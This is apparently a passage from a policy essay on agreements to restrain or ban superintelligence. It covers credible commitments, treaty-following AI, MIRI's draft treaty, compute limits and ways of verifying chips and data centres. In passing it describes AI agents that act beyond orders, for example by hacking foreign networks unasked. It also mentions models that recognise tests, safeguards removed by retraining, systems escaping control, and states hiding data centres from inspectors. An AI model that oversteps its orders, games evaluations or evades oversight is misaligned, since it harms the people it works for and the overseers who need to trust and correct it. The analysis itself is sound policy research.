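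Sunk costs fail this test. A restrained government would pay up to 50 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 150 because it would also get a chance to dominate. The aggressive government will therefore pay any price that the restrained one will, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state owes them whether or not it keeps its word.

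Tying hands could work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100. An aggressive government would make the same pledge as a restrained one to avoid an early attack, so the rival can rely only on the penalty. Leaders who break public promises usually lose their reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant country might not need those dealings. There would still be some loss, because ruling the world by fear may be less attractive than being rich and admired, but Patell and Guest doubt that this loss would be large enough.

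Congress could make it politically harder for a president to break such a promise by demanding a say before a war starts. Its say is now limited. In 2011, while at the State Department, Koh defended the air strikes on Libya by arguing that they were not "hostilities" and so were not subject to the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. A reform would also need careful wording to cover attacks by AI. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 Senate bill, applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a first strike by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and finish in an hour.

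Reducible costs are more promising, because they don't depend on voters or on the goodwill of other states. The United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it attacked. In the example, a deposit worth more than 100 would be enough. The United States could, for instance, keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely every day, while the host kept the power to seize or destroy them. This also avoids a problem with ordinary deposits, where a patient aggressor could wait to get its money back and then attack.

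It is hard to say how large the deposit should be, because wealth that seems enormous now might be trivial after superintelligence. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing things that AI could not make more of, such as prized historical artefacts. Congress seems unlikely to send the Declaration of Independence abroad on these terms. An aggressor might also take the deposit back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the victim at the same time.

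A related idea is a penalty that takes effect automatically. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism, under which UN sanctions returned if a party reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. For AI, the equivalent might be a switch that cuts power to a country's military data centres when sensors indicate that it has launched a first strike. But a false alarm could disarm a country that had done nothing wrong.

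### Taking the option away

The most convincing promise would be one that the United States could no longer break. Patell and Guest call such arrangements foreclosure guarantees. One version would remove dangerous abilities from American AI systems, such as planning devastating cyberattacks. Another would keep those abilities but make the systems refuse to use them to violate another country's sovereignty, even if a general ordered it. A developer could write this rule into its model specification, the document that describes how it wants its model to behave, and train the model to follow it.

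*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes AI agents that would carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. It builds on *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes AI agents that obey human laws. Before acting, a treaty-following agent would spend some computing time working out whether the treaty allowed the action, and refuse if it did not. The states could set up a tribunal to settle what the treaty's text means.

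Even governments that mean to keep their promises have a reason to want this. A loyal but lawless AI agent might break into a foreign network without orders because it judged that its government would benefit. The victim could not tell whether anyone had ordered the intrusion and would probably assume that someone had. AI agents also lack some of the restraints on human officials, who may refuse an order on moral grounds, leak it to the press or fear prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 3*, warned that lawless agents would make it harder to believe any promise about what a country will do after it has AGI.

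Developers can't yet build such an agent reliably. Users regularly get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent. *Mind The Gap* (2026) questions the assumption that a model can "reflect" on a legal issue and then decide to refuse. A model could also write an excellent legal opinion and then act against it.

Even if engineers solved this problem, rivals would still have to check the result. Patell and Guest say rivals would need to verify that the American systems they know about are unable or unwilling to attack them, and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about. The first check might mean showing foreign inspectors how the best models work, which could help a rival build its own. It would also have to be done repeatedly, since anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. The second check might require tracking a large share of the computing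 power in the United States. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks.

Even an AI system that refuses to attack anyone might discover a new material or engine that the armed forces could use to build weapons. Preventing this would mean forbidding the system to help with much useful research. The system might also help to build a successor that doesn't refuse, so the rule against attacking would have to survive every new generation. Making a rule that durable could be dangerous, because developers may need to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and someone could use the same technique to make a bad rule permanent.

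Weapons might be easier to restrict than a superintelligence. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to detect whether an attack had really happened, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disables itself when it enters a certain country's airspace would be simpler, because it only needs to detect its location. But this would reassure nobody if the United States kept plenty of missiles without that restriction.

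If AI makes it easier for countries to commit to their promises, it could also make their threats more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments could also enable extortion and brinkmanship. A government that could bind its AI systems never to attack could also bind them to attack automatically unless a rival gave in.

### The record of no-first-use pledges

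Several nuclear powers have similarly promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China made this promise in 1964, the Soviet Union in 1982 and India in 1998, according to the encyclopedia entry *No first use*. Russia dropped the Soviet pledge in 1993.

The Soviet pledge seems to have changed very little. Military leaders secretly kept their existing doctrine, as Gural notes in *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition*, and NATO governments doubted the promise at the time. China and India did more to make their pledges believable. For decades China kept a fairly small arsenal and stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have made a surprise attack slower and easier to spot. But *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy* notes that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has sometimes been dismissive of the Chinese pledge.

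In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024) studied how rivals reacted to all three pledges. They found that rivals believed a pledge only if relations were already fairly good or if the country making it had no ability to strike first. Those conditions are rare. If relations were hostile and the country had even a latent ability to strike first, its rivals assumed it might do so.

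The United States has never pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a sceptical think tank, says the Obama administration reportedly twice considered and rejected the idea. Ramanathan and Pareek (2021) explain that American allies have resisted a similar declaration because they fear it would embolden their enemies. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that earlier studies exaggerated the drawbacks of a pledge and underestimated its benefits, partly because they left out its effects on the spread of nuclear weapons.

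States also tend to renounce first use when they don't need it for their defense. NATO refused during the Cold War because it relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. Similarly, a country that is behind in AI could easily promise never to use superintelligence first, because it would give up little. The leading country's promise would matter most to other countries but would be the hardest to get.

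The second condition that Talmadge and colleagues identified is more useful for AI. Rivals believe a state's promise not to strike first if the state is unable to do so. For superintelligence, meeting that condition would require either guarantees that engineers can't yet provide or a decision not to build the system.

### The more hopeful case

The argument so far assumes the rival is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Real governments are much less sure, and Patell and Guest think this makes restraint considerably more practical. A rival may doubt that any AI could give one country such an advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone.

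The chance that the United States will dominate a rival is the product of these three chances. A rival that puts them at 50%, 80% and 70% therefore estimates a 28% chance of being dominated. If it would attack at anything above 20%, as in the earlier example, it attacks. To prevent this, the United States only has to bring the third chance down from 70% to 50%, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 is 20%. If the rival were certain of the first two, the third would have to fall to 20%.

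A public pledge, a rule in the model specification, stronger oversight by Congress and the appointment of officials known for caution might together achieve a reduction of that size, though none would be enough alone. The promise may not have to last forever, because if the rival expects to catch up in a few years, it needs reassurance only until then.

This argument is convincing for the near future, but it gets weaker as AI improves. If American systems began to do what people now only speculate about, the first two figures would rise towards 100%, and most of the reassurance would have to come from the promise itself. Some signals could speed this up. For example, a rival might take new rules for secret AI weapons programmes as a sign that such weapons were close.

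### Banning use or banning construction

The leading country would find a ban on use much easier to accept than a ban on development, because its companies could continue their research and sell the results. Governments could agree on a text fairly quickly, and the ban could also cover existing AI systems. Countries already make or negotiate limited promises of this kind, such as the understanding between the United States and China that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons. These promises are easier to believe than one about superintelligence, because a country that broke them could still be punished.

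A ban on using superintelligence against other countries does not address loss of control. A government could keep its promise and still build a system that escaped and harmed everyone. Such a ban also gives little warning, because the first clear evidence of a breach might be the attack itself. By contrast, a state that broke a ban on building superintelligence would do so while others were still strong enough to respond.

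Powell's model also supports a ban on building superintelligence, because the danger comes from the shift in power. Chadefaux (2011) asks in *Bargaining over power* why a rising state doesn't give up some of its future strength, and notes that states have done so by creating demilitarised zones and abandoning weapons programmes. A country that agreed not to build superintelligence would also be giving up future strength.

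A believable ban on using superintelligence against other countries might require nearly as much inspection as a ban on building it, while leaving the most dangerous systems in place. Under either ban, rivals who want proof that no hidden system could attack them have to search for secret data centres. Supporters of a ban on use usually argue that it would be less intrusive, which is true if countries accept a written promise without such proof.

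The promise might also fail to protect weaker countries. The United States has a reason to reassure China, which could start a very damaging war. It has much less reason to put chips or treasures at risk to reassure a country that could not threaten it, and most of the 184 UN members without nuclear weapons are in that position. A ban on building superintelligence would protect them too, even if the great powers agreed to it only out of fear of each other.

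## Agreements not to build superintelligence

States that agreed not to build superintelligence would have to stop development well before reaching it, because nobody can predict which training run would produce it. Proposed agreements therefore limit things that inspectors can measure, especially computing power. The proposals differ on how low the limits should be, and critics doubt that any fixed limit would remain effective for long.

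### From a compute cap to a full draft

One of the earliest complete treaty texts is Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). States would regulate AI systems trained with more than 10^21 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24, for both civilians and armed forces. They would also ban AGI and superintelligence, regardless of the compute used. The parties would review the limits in Geneva at least once a year and negotiate the creation of an international agency. That agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

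Miotti's proposed ban covers developing, possessing and using any AI system above a compute limit. GPT-4 was already on sale and had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so any state that joined would have had to take it off the market.

The idea reached a much larger public in October 2025 through the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The signatories include Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's website shows more than 71,000 signatures. The one-sentence statement is easy to sign partly because it doesn't say who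 would enforce the ban or how anyone would measure a consensus.

MIRI tried to fill in those details a month later with a fifteen-article draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 restates the articles for general readers. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that version, a council of 15 countries would have made most decisions by majority vote. In the November draft, the council has two members, the United States and China.

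### Who would decide

The two governments would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto anything proposed by the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. They could add members to the council later. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the rules quickly, and that no agreement would work without these two countries.

Countries outside the council could only recommend amendments, which would take effect once the council agreed on them. A country such as Brazil would therefore be accepting inspections and any rules the United States and China later agreed on. It could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

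Either government can veto a lasting change to the limits, which makes them hard to weaken but also hard to tighten. The head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. This is a serious flaw if the limits have to keep falling as algorithms improve.

### What the draft forbids

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the parties would treat any unauthorised work beyond the agreed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

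Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be forbidden, though the technical body could allow them for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, give officials supervised access to its data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree to the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

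Scher and colleagues would let existing models stay in use but bar anyone from training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. They chose this rule because developers have already published the weights of many large models, and no government can recall them.

They would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. Their compute limit is a cautious guess, set at a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which they considered close to the state of the art in August 2025.

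The chip rules are meant to stop anyone from secretly breaking the training limits. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s manage 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so the time they need to reach the upper limit is

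10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. They would reach the lower limit in 18 days. Scher and colleagues get two years and one week, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that the H100 handles twice as fast. Either way, a forbidden run on unmonitored chips would be very slow.

The limit of 16 H100s also applies to memory, which matters for running models as well as training them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, but the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 3,000, or 1,500 if each parameter is stored in half a byte. People could keep copies of the model, but they would struggle to run it at a useful speed outside a monitored site.

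### Why the draft restricts research

A cap on FLOP gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. On that trend, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take

10^24 / 3^t

after t years. After three years that is 27 times less.

| Years of progress | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s | Time on one H100 |
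|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 79 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 26 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days | 3 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7 days | 4 months |

After a little over four years, the run would fall below 10^22 FLOP, and nobody would have to report it. Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit on cluster size. To offset a threefold improvement each year, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to roughly half of one after three. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the treaty would soon have to cover ordinary home computers.

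Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose slowing progress in algorithms instead. Steady progress would give some warning that the limits were failing, but a sudden advance might not. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. Someone might also find a way to build AI that hardly depends on large training runs.

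The restrictions would cover research on more capable or cheaper general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would classify each topic as "controlled", meaning officials review the work, or "prohibited". Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

Fairly few people are involved. The leading AI companies have an estimated 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

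The draft's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. This precedent is only partly encouraging. American courts never settled whether the rule violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine, in 1979. Also, the government ran most nuclear research in 1946, whereas companies and universities around the world already know how to train large models.

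The threefold figure is also uncertain. Some researchers think much of the saving appears only in very large training runs. If so, small clusters improve more slowly than the table suggests, and a cap on compute could stay effective for longer without limits on research.

### How the ban would start and end

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. Their possible route begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so a promise about use would come before the ban on building superintelligence. The two governments would then tell each other about their most important systems, give notice of large training runs and test ways of checking chips, with binding limits to follow.

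The early stages would have some value even if the later ones never happened, but they would also take time. If it takes five years to build trust and algorithms improve threefold a year, the limits in the final text would have to be about 240 times lower than limits agreed at the start to have the same effect.

Under the proposal, the ban would have no end date, but governments might lift it once alignment researchers had years of success behind them and experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. They could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Since the council decides by consensus, either country could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

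Researchers might never meet these conditions under the ban, because they may need very capable systems to test whether a method works on them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He hopes that AI systems about as capable as human researchers would do much of the work. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs might not be trustworthy enough to help, and that AGIs capable enough to solve the problem would be more dangerous to create. If Kokotajlo is right about human researchers and Scher and colleagues are right about AGIs, the pause could last for generations.

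### Other designs

Other proposals would let AI development go further, though they don't all address the same danger. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten, two of whom work at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, propose a treaty that would stop development only when there is a warning sign. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers above a compute threshold, covering both their models and their security. The institutes could order a pause if they judged the risks unacceptable.

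A government that doubts the danger could sign this treaty, because it would require little of it until auditors found a model dangerous. The treaty is meant mainly to prevent loss of control over AI. Auditors could also flag a model that was dangerously good at cyberattacks, but a government that wanted such a model might press its own institute to approve it.

Warnings may also be unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. They also cite an argument that a model that can't do something dangerous in a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that can may still be harmless in practice. But a model's failure to do something dangerous is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises the test. Officials could also disagree about what counts as a warning, since some would pause over the hard-to-contain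 models that Mills reported and others would wait until a model caused serious harm.

The warning might also come too late. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* notes that another breakthrough like the transformer might bring AGI within a few months of training, so the rules would have to be in place beforehand.

A looser idea is to agree on red lines, which are things that AI must never do. In September 2025 more than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to do this by the end of 2026. They suggested several possible lines but did not choose among them. One was a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, which would reduce the risk of losing control. Another was a ban on AI in nuclear warfare, which would limit what states do to each other. An agreement could therefore address both dangers,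 but a limit on how states use AI is only as believable as the governments that promise to respect it. States could also end up crossing every line at once if they built a superintelligence that ignored them.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the MIRI draft. It begins with national laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then stop rivalry between states or a rogue project from causing those controls to collapse. The plan addresses both rogue projects and the use of superintelligence against other countries, because preventing its development also prevents its use. The fixed period gives governments and companies a date to plan around, though researchers might not have solved the safety problem by then.

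Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes banning both AGI and superintelligence and building less general tools instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the controls in eight proposals. Aguirre's proposal relies on licences for developers, approval before training, and chips that authorities can switch off. These controls suit companies that want to operate legally. The comparison lists nothing in his plan for finding hidden data centres, so the plan would do less to stop a government determined to cheat.

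Another approach is to build AGI jointly. Scholefield and colleagues describe several versions. In one, only a Multinational AGI Consortium could train models above 10^24 FLOP. In another, by Tolga Bilge, only a joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and not even the laboratory could exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Our World in Data estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about 38 times that upper limit. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* suggests putting most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites under an international body. Its model is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four other countries put the raw materials of war under a common authority in the 1950s.

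A joint project to build superintelligence is meant to prevent both its hostile use and a race to build it. No country would have a superintelligence of its own, and engineers could take their time because they would have no competitors. But they would still be trying to build one, and Scher and colleagues object that an international body knows no better than a company how to align it. The host country could also seize the laboratory. It would then have the most advanced AI in the world and no competitors, which is the outcome the project was supposed to prevent.

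The newest plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), would slow development rather than stop it. Under its Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal that each can verify. The plan's approach to research is almost the opposite of the MIRI draft's. Companies would publish how they train their models, so that everyone could spot dangerous methods and other countries could catch up. It addresses both dangers, because slower progress leaves time for safety work and no single country gets far ahead. However, a secret project could also use the published algorithms and would then need fewer chips.

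A slowdown could also make a later race worse. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on LessWrong, warns that if the deal collapsed after years of chip production, the race would resume with far more compute. To prevent this, the plan calls for destroying chips installed after the deal if it breaks down. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side would hold kill switches for the other's chips. The MIRI draft lets the council cap chip production for a similar reason.

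According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%. Given those odds, someone could reasonably prefer a complete ban if it were as likely to happen and to last. A ban is probably less likely, because governments and companies would have to give up more.

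### What the ban would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI. A cure that a stronger model would have found in 2030 might come decades later, or never. But they say people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI were frozen at today's level, it would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Existing models have become more useful since Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, so a freeze would now preserve more benefits.

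The ban would also give governments new powers to register chips, question researchers and monitor their workplaces. The paper acknowledges that a repressive government could abuse these powers, but argues that the alternative is worse because an obedient superintelligence might put between one and ten people in charge of everyone else. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is fairly near. Others would see a definite loss of freedom now in exchange for protection from something that may never happen. As long as home computers stay exempt, though, inspections would not directly affect most people.

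American critics would object to giving up a lead. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks and say that racing would be more dangerous. But the United States would keep its large advantage in chips, because the draft doesn't require it to hand any over. If the agreement collapsed, American companies would restart with far more hardware than their Chinese rivals. That might reassure Washington, but Salib expects China to refuse an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. The council could let China produce more chips until it caught up, but only if the American member agreed.

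Many researchers find limits on science the hardest part of such an agreement to accept. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argue that progress in algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on compute. It would be difficult to decide which research to restrict, because a better way to train a medical model may also improve a general one. Officials who feared a mistake would be tempted to prohibit both kinds of research. The restrictions could also block experiments by alignment researchers.

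The thresholds could also become outdated. Both the MIRI draft and Miotti's treaty allow for revisions, but if reviews were yearly, the compute needed for a given capability would fall threefold between them. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The drift between reviews would then be only about 20%, but two rival governments would have to agree on new thresholds six times a year.

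### Would the draft still work if states signed it today?

Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 makes the same claim. They also warned that progress in AI could make the claim false, and AI advanced a great deal in 2026.

The limit on training still works fairly well. GPT-6 Astra's training run was far above it, so the limit would still stop companies from building ever larger models. But the margin of safety has shrunk. If algorithms improved threefold in the past year, a developer could now match DeepSeek-V3 with a run of 10^24 FLOP. Negotiators could restore the margin by cutting the limit to about a third of its current level.

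Hidden data centres are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding them is the first control to fail as dangerous training runs need less compute. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would exceed even the original compute limit in three days.

The draft's weakest point is now the models that companies have already trained. It allows these to keep running because the systems that existed in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much towards building a superintelligence. It adds that if a model could automate a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how people used it as well as how they trained new ones. That may happen soon. Companies now have stronger models than in August 2025, and Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

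Under the draft, a company could keep such a model and run thousands of copies in a monitored data centre. The company couldn't legally have them work on forbidden algorithms, but inspectors would have to distinguish that work from ordinary programming and mathematics. Scher and colleagues say that checking how people use a capable model may be much harder than detecting a training run, or even impossible. As a fallback, they would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. This could still work, but it would remove many of the benefits meant to make the ban bearable.

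As of December 2026, the claim of technical sufficiency is doubtful unless governments are willing to switch off a large share of the world's AI chips or take the strongest existing models out of use. Miotti's treaty would have taken those models out of use from the start, because it prohibits possessing or using any model above the cap. That would have meant withdrawing a few chatbots in 2023, but today it would mean withdrawing nearly every leading AI system, including open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

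## Finding a hidden national project

A government that gives up superintelligence will want to know whether the other parties have done the same. Satellites can't photograph an algorithm, so most verification plans track chips instead. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: monitoring the chips that countries have declared, preventing newly made chips from being diverted, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. The eight proposals they compare focus mostly on declared chips. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task inspectors did worst, which is probably finding undeclared chips.

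### Watching declared chips

When a treaty took effect, owners would report their AI chips and inspectors would visit to count them. This would cover most of the world's AI chips fairly easily, because a few companies own them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, and the simplest remedy is to send inspectors to the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready to use today, but inspections take a lot of staff and can't cover a site continuously. Tamper-proof cameras could monitor the site between visits.

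Inspectors could also check an operator's account of its work. During a training run, the operator would save copies of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would repeat the calculations for a few randomly chosen intervals on a separate cluster that both countries trust. If they ended up with the same weights, the account would probably be true. They would then compare the total computing time that the declared jobs needed with what the chips could have done, using power meters on the servers to estimate how hard the chips had worked.

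This accounting has to be extremely accurate. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors could account for 99% of that, the remaining 1% would be about 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's upper limit for a single training run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept that sensors outside the chips will always leave some computing unexplained, so these sensors suit agreements that would still work if a small amount went unexplained.

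Secrecy is another obstacle, since no company wants foreign inspectors reading its models' weights. Confidential computing could partly address this by running a program inside a sealed part of the chip after both sides have approved the code. The inspectors' program could examine a model there and send out only a "pass" or a "fail". According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, today's chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government.

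The same report favours the cruder method of limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The chips could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. A large training run would be difficult, because its chips constantly have to send each other updates to the weights. However, engineers are developing training methods that exchange updates less often, which would make slow connections less of a barrier.

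If inspectors still can't tell what some chips are doing, they can have those chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could therefore monitor declared chips even if the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling. Inspectors would have to monitor more sites at greater expense, but they would know where the sites were.

### Keeping new chips from slipping away

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. The parties would halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for now, because a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret.

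A chip could also help prove where it is. Servers at known locations would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats key extraction as the method's main security problem.

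American export controls show how many chips can get past a looser system. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the computing power in China. Working together at 40% of full speed, that many chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about an hour.

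Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

A treaty would have some advantages over export controls. China has had no reason to help the United States enforce its controls, whereas a party to an agreement would have promised to report its imports. Manufacturers would also keep records of each chip, so a missing shipment would be noticed sooner. But tracking new chips can't locate those that smugglers have already delivered, so inspectors would have to search for any that their owners didn't declare.

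### Finding chips that nobody declared

If tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. They could begin with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million had gone to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown buyers.

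Many of those buyers are probably ordinary businesses. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, firms that run their own models, and scientific laboratories among them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. The bound isn't very reassuring, since a million H100s could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about four weeks.

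An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's chips. That figure came from *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites, so it didn't measure what a full search could find. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites.

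Only three of the 86 sites are in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps the same data, attributes the low count to the limits of open sources and warns against treating it as evidence of where companies are building. Public research is therefore least complete on China, the country American negotiators would most want to check.

Satellites work well for finding large data centres. A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of the resulting heat, usually through tall cooling towers or large chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images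 but missed all four of the smaller ones.

The time to reach a given amount of training is easy to calculate. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they reach 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 / (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. The same calculation for other sites shows why falling compute requirements matter so much:

| Size of site (H100s) | Power | What a satellite sees | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to match GPT-6 Astra |
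|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 9 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital | 29 days | 75 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10 months | 745 years |

If training a dangerous system took as much compute as training GPT-6 Astra, any site that could do it within a year would be enormous. But a site too small for satellites to recognise could finish a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train dangerous systems, which moves them from the right-hand column towards the one beside it.

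There are also far more small sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 100-chip site's electricity use would look normal for a mid-sized business that runs refrigerators or operates around the clock. By contrast, chip tracking and monitoring of declared sites don't depend on telling one building from another, so lower limits weaken them less.

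All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if their owners don't try to conceal them. If a government does try, inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though sites near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

These thresholds could be too high or too low. The 10,000 figure rests on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may have much better methods. But hardly anyone has studied how well a determined state could hide a data centre.

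### Searching the power grid

A developer could also avoid needing a large building by spreading a training run over many small sites. Each site would train its own copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates with the others. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity companies could find such sites.

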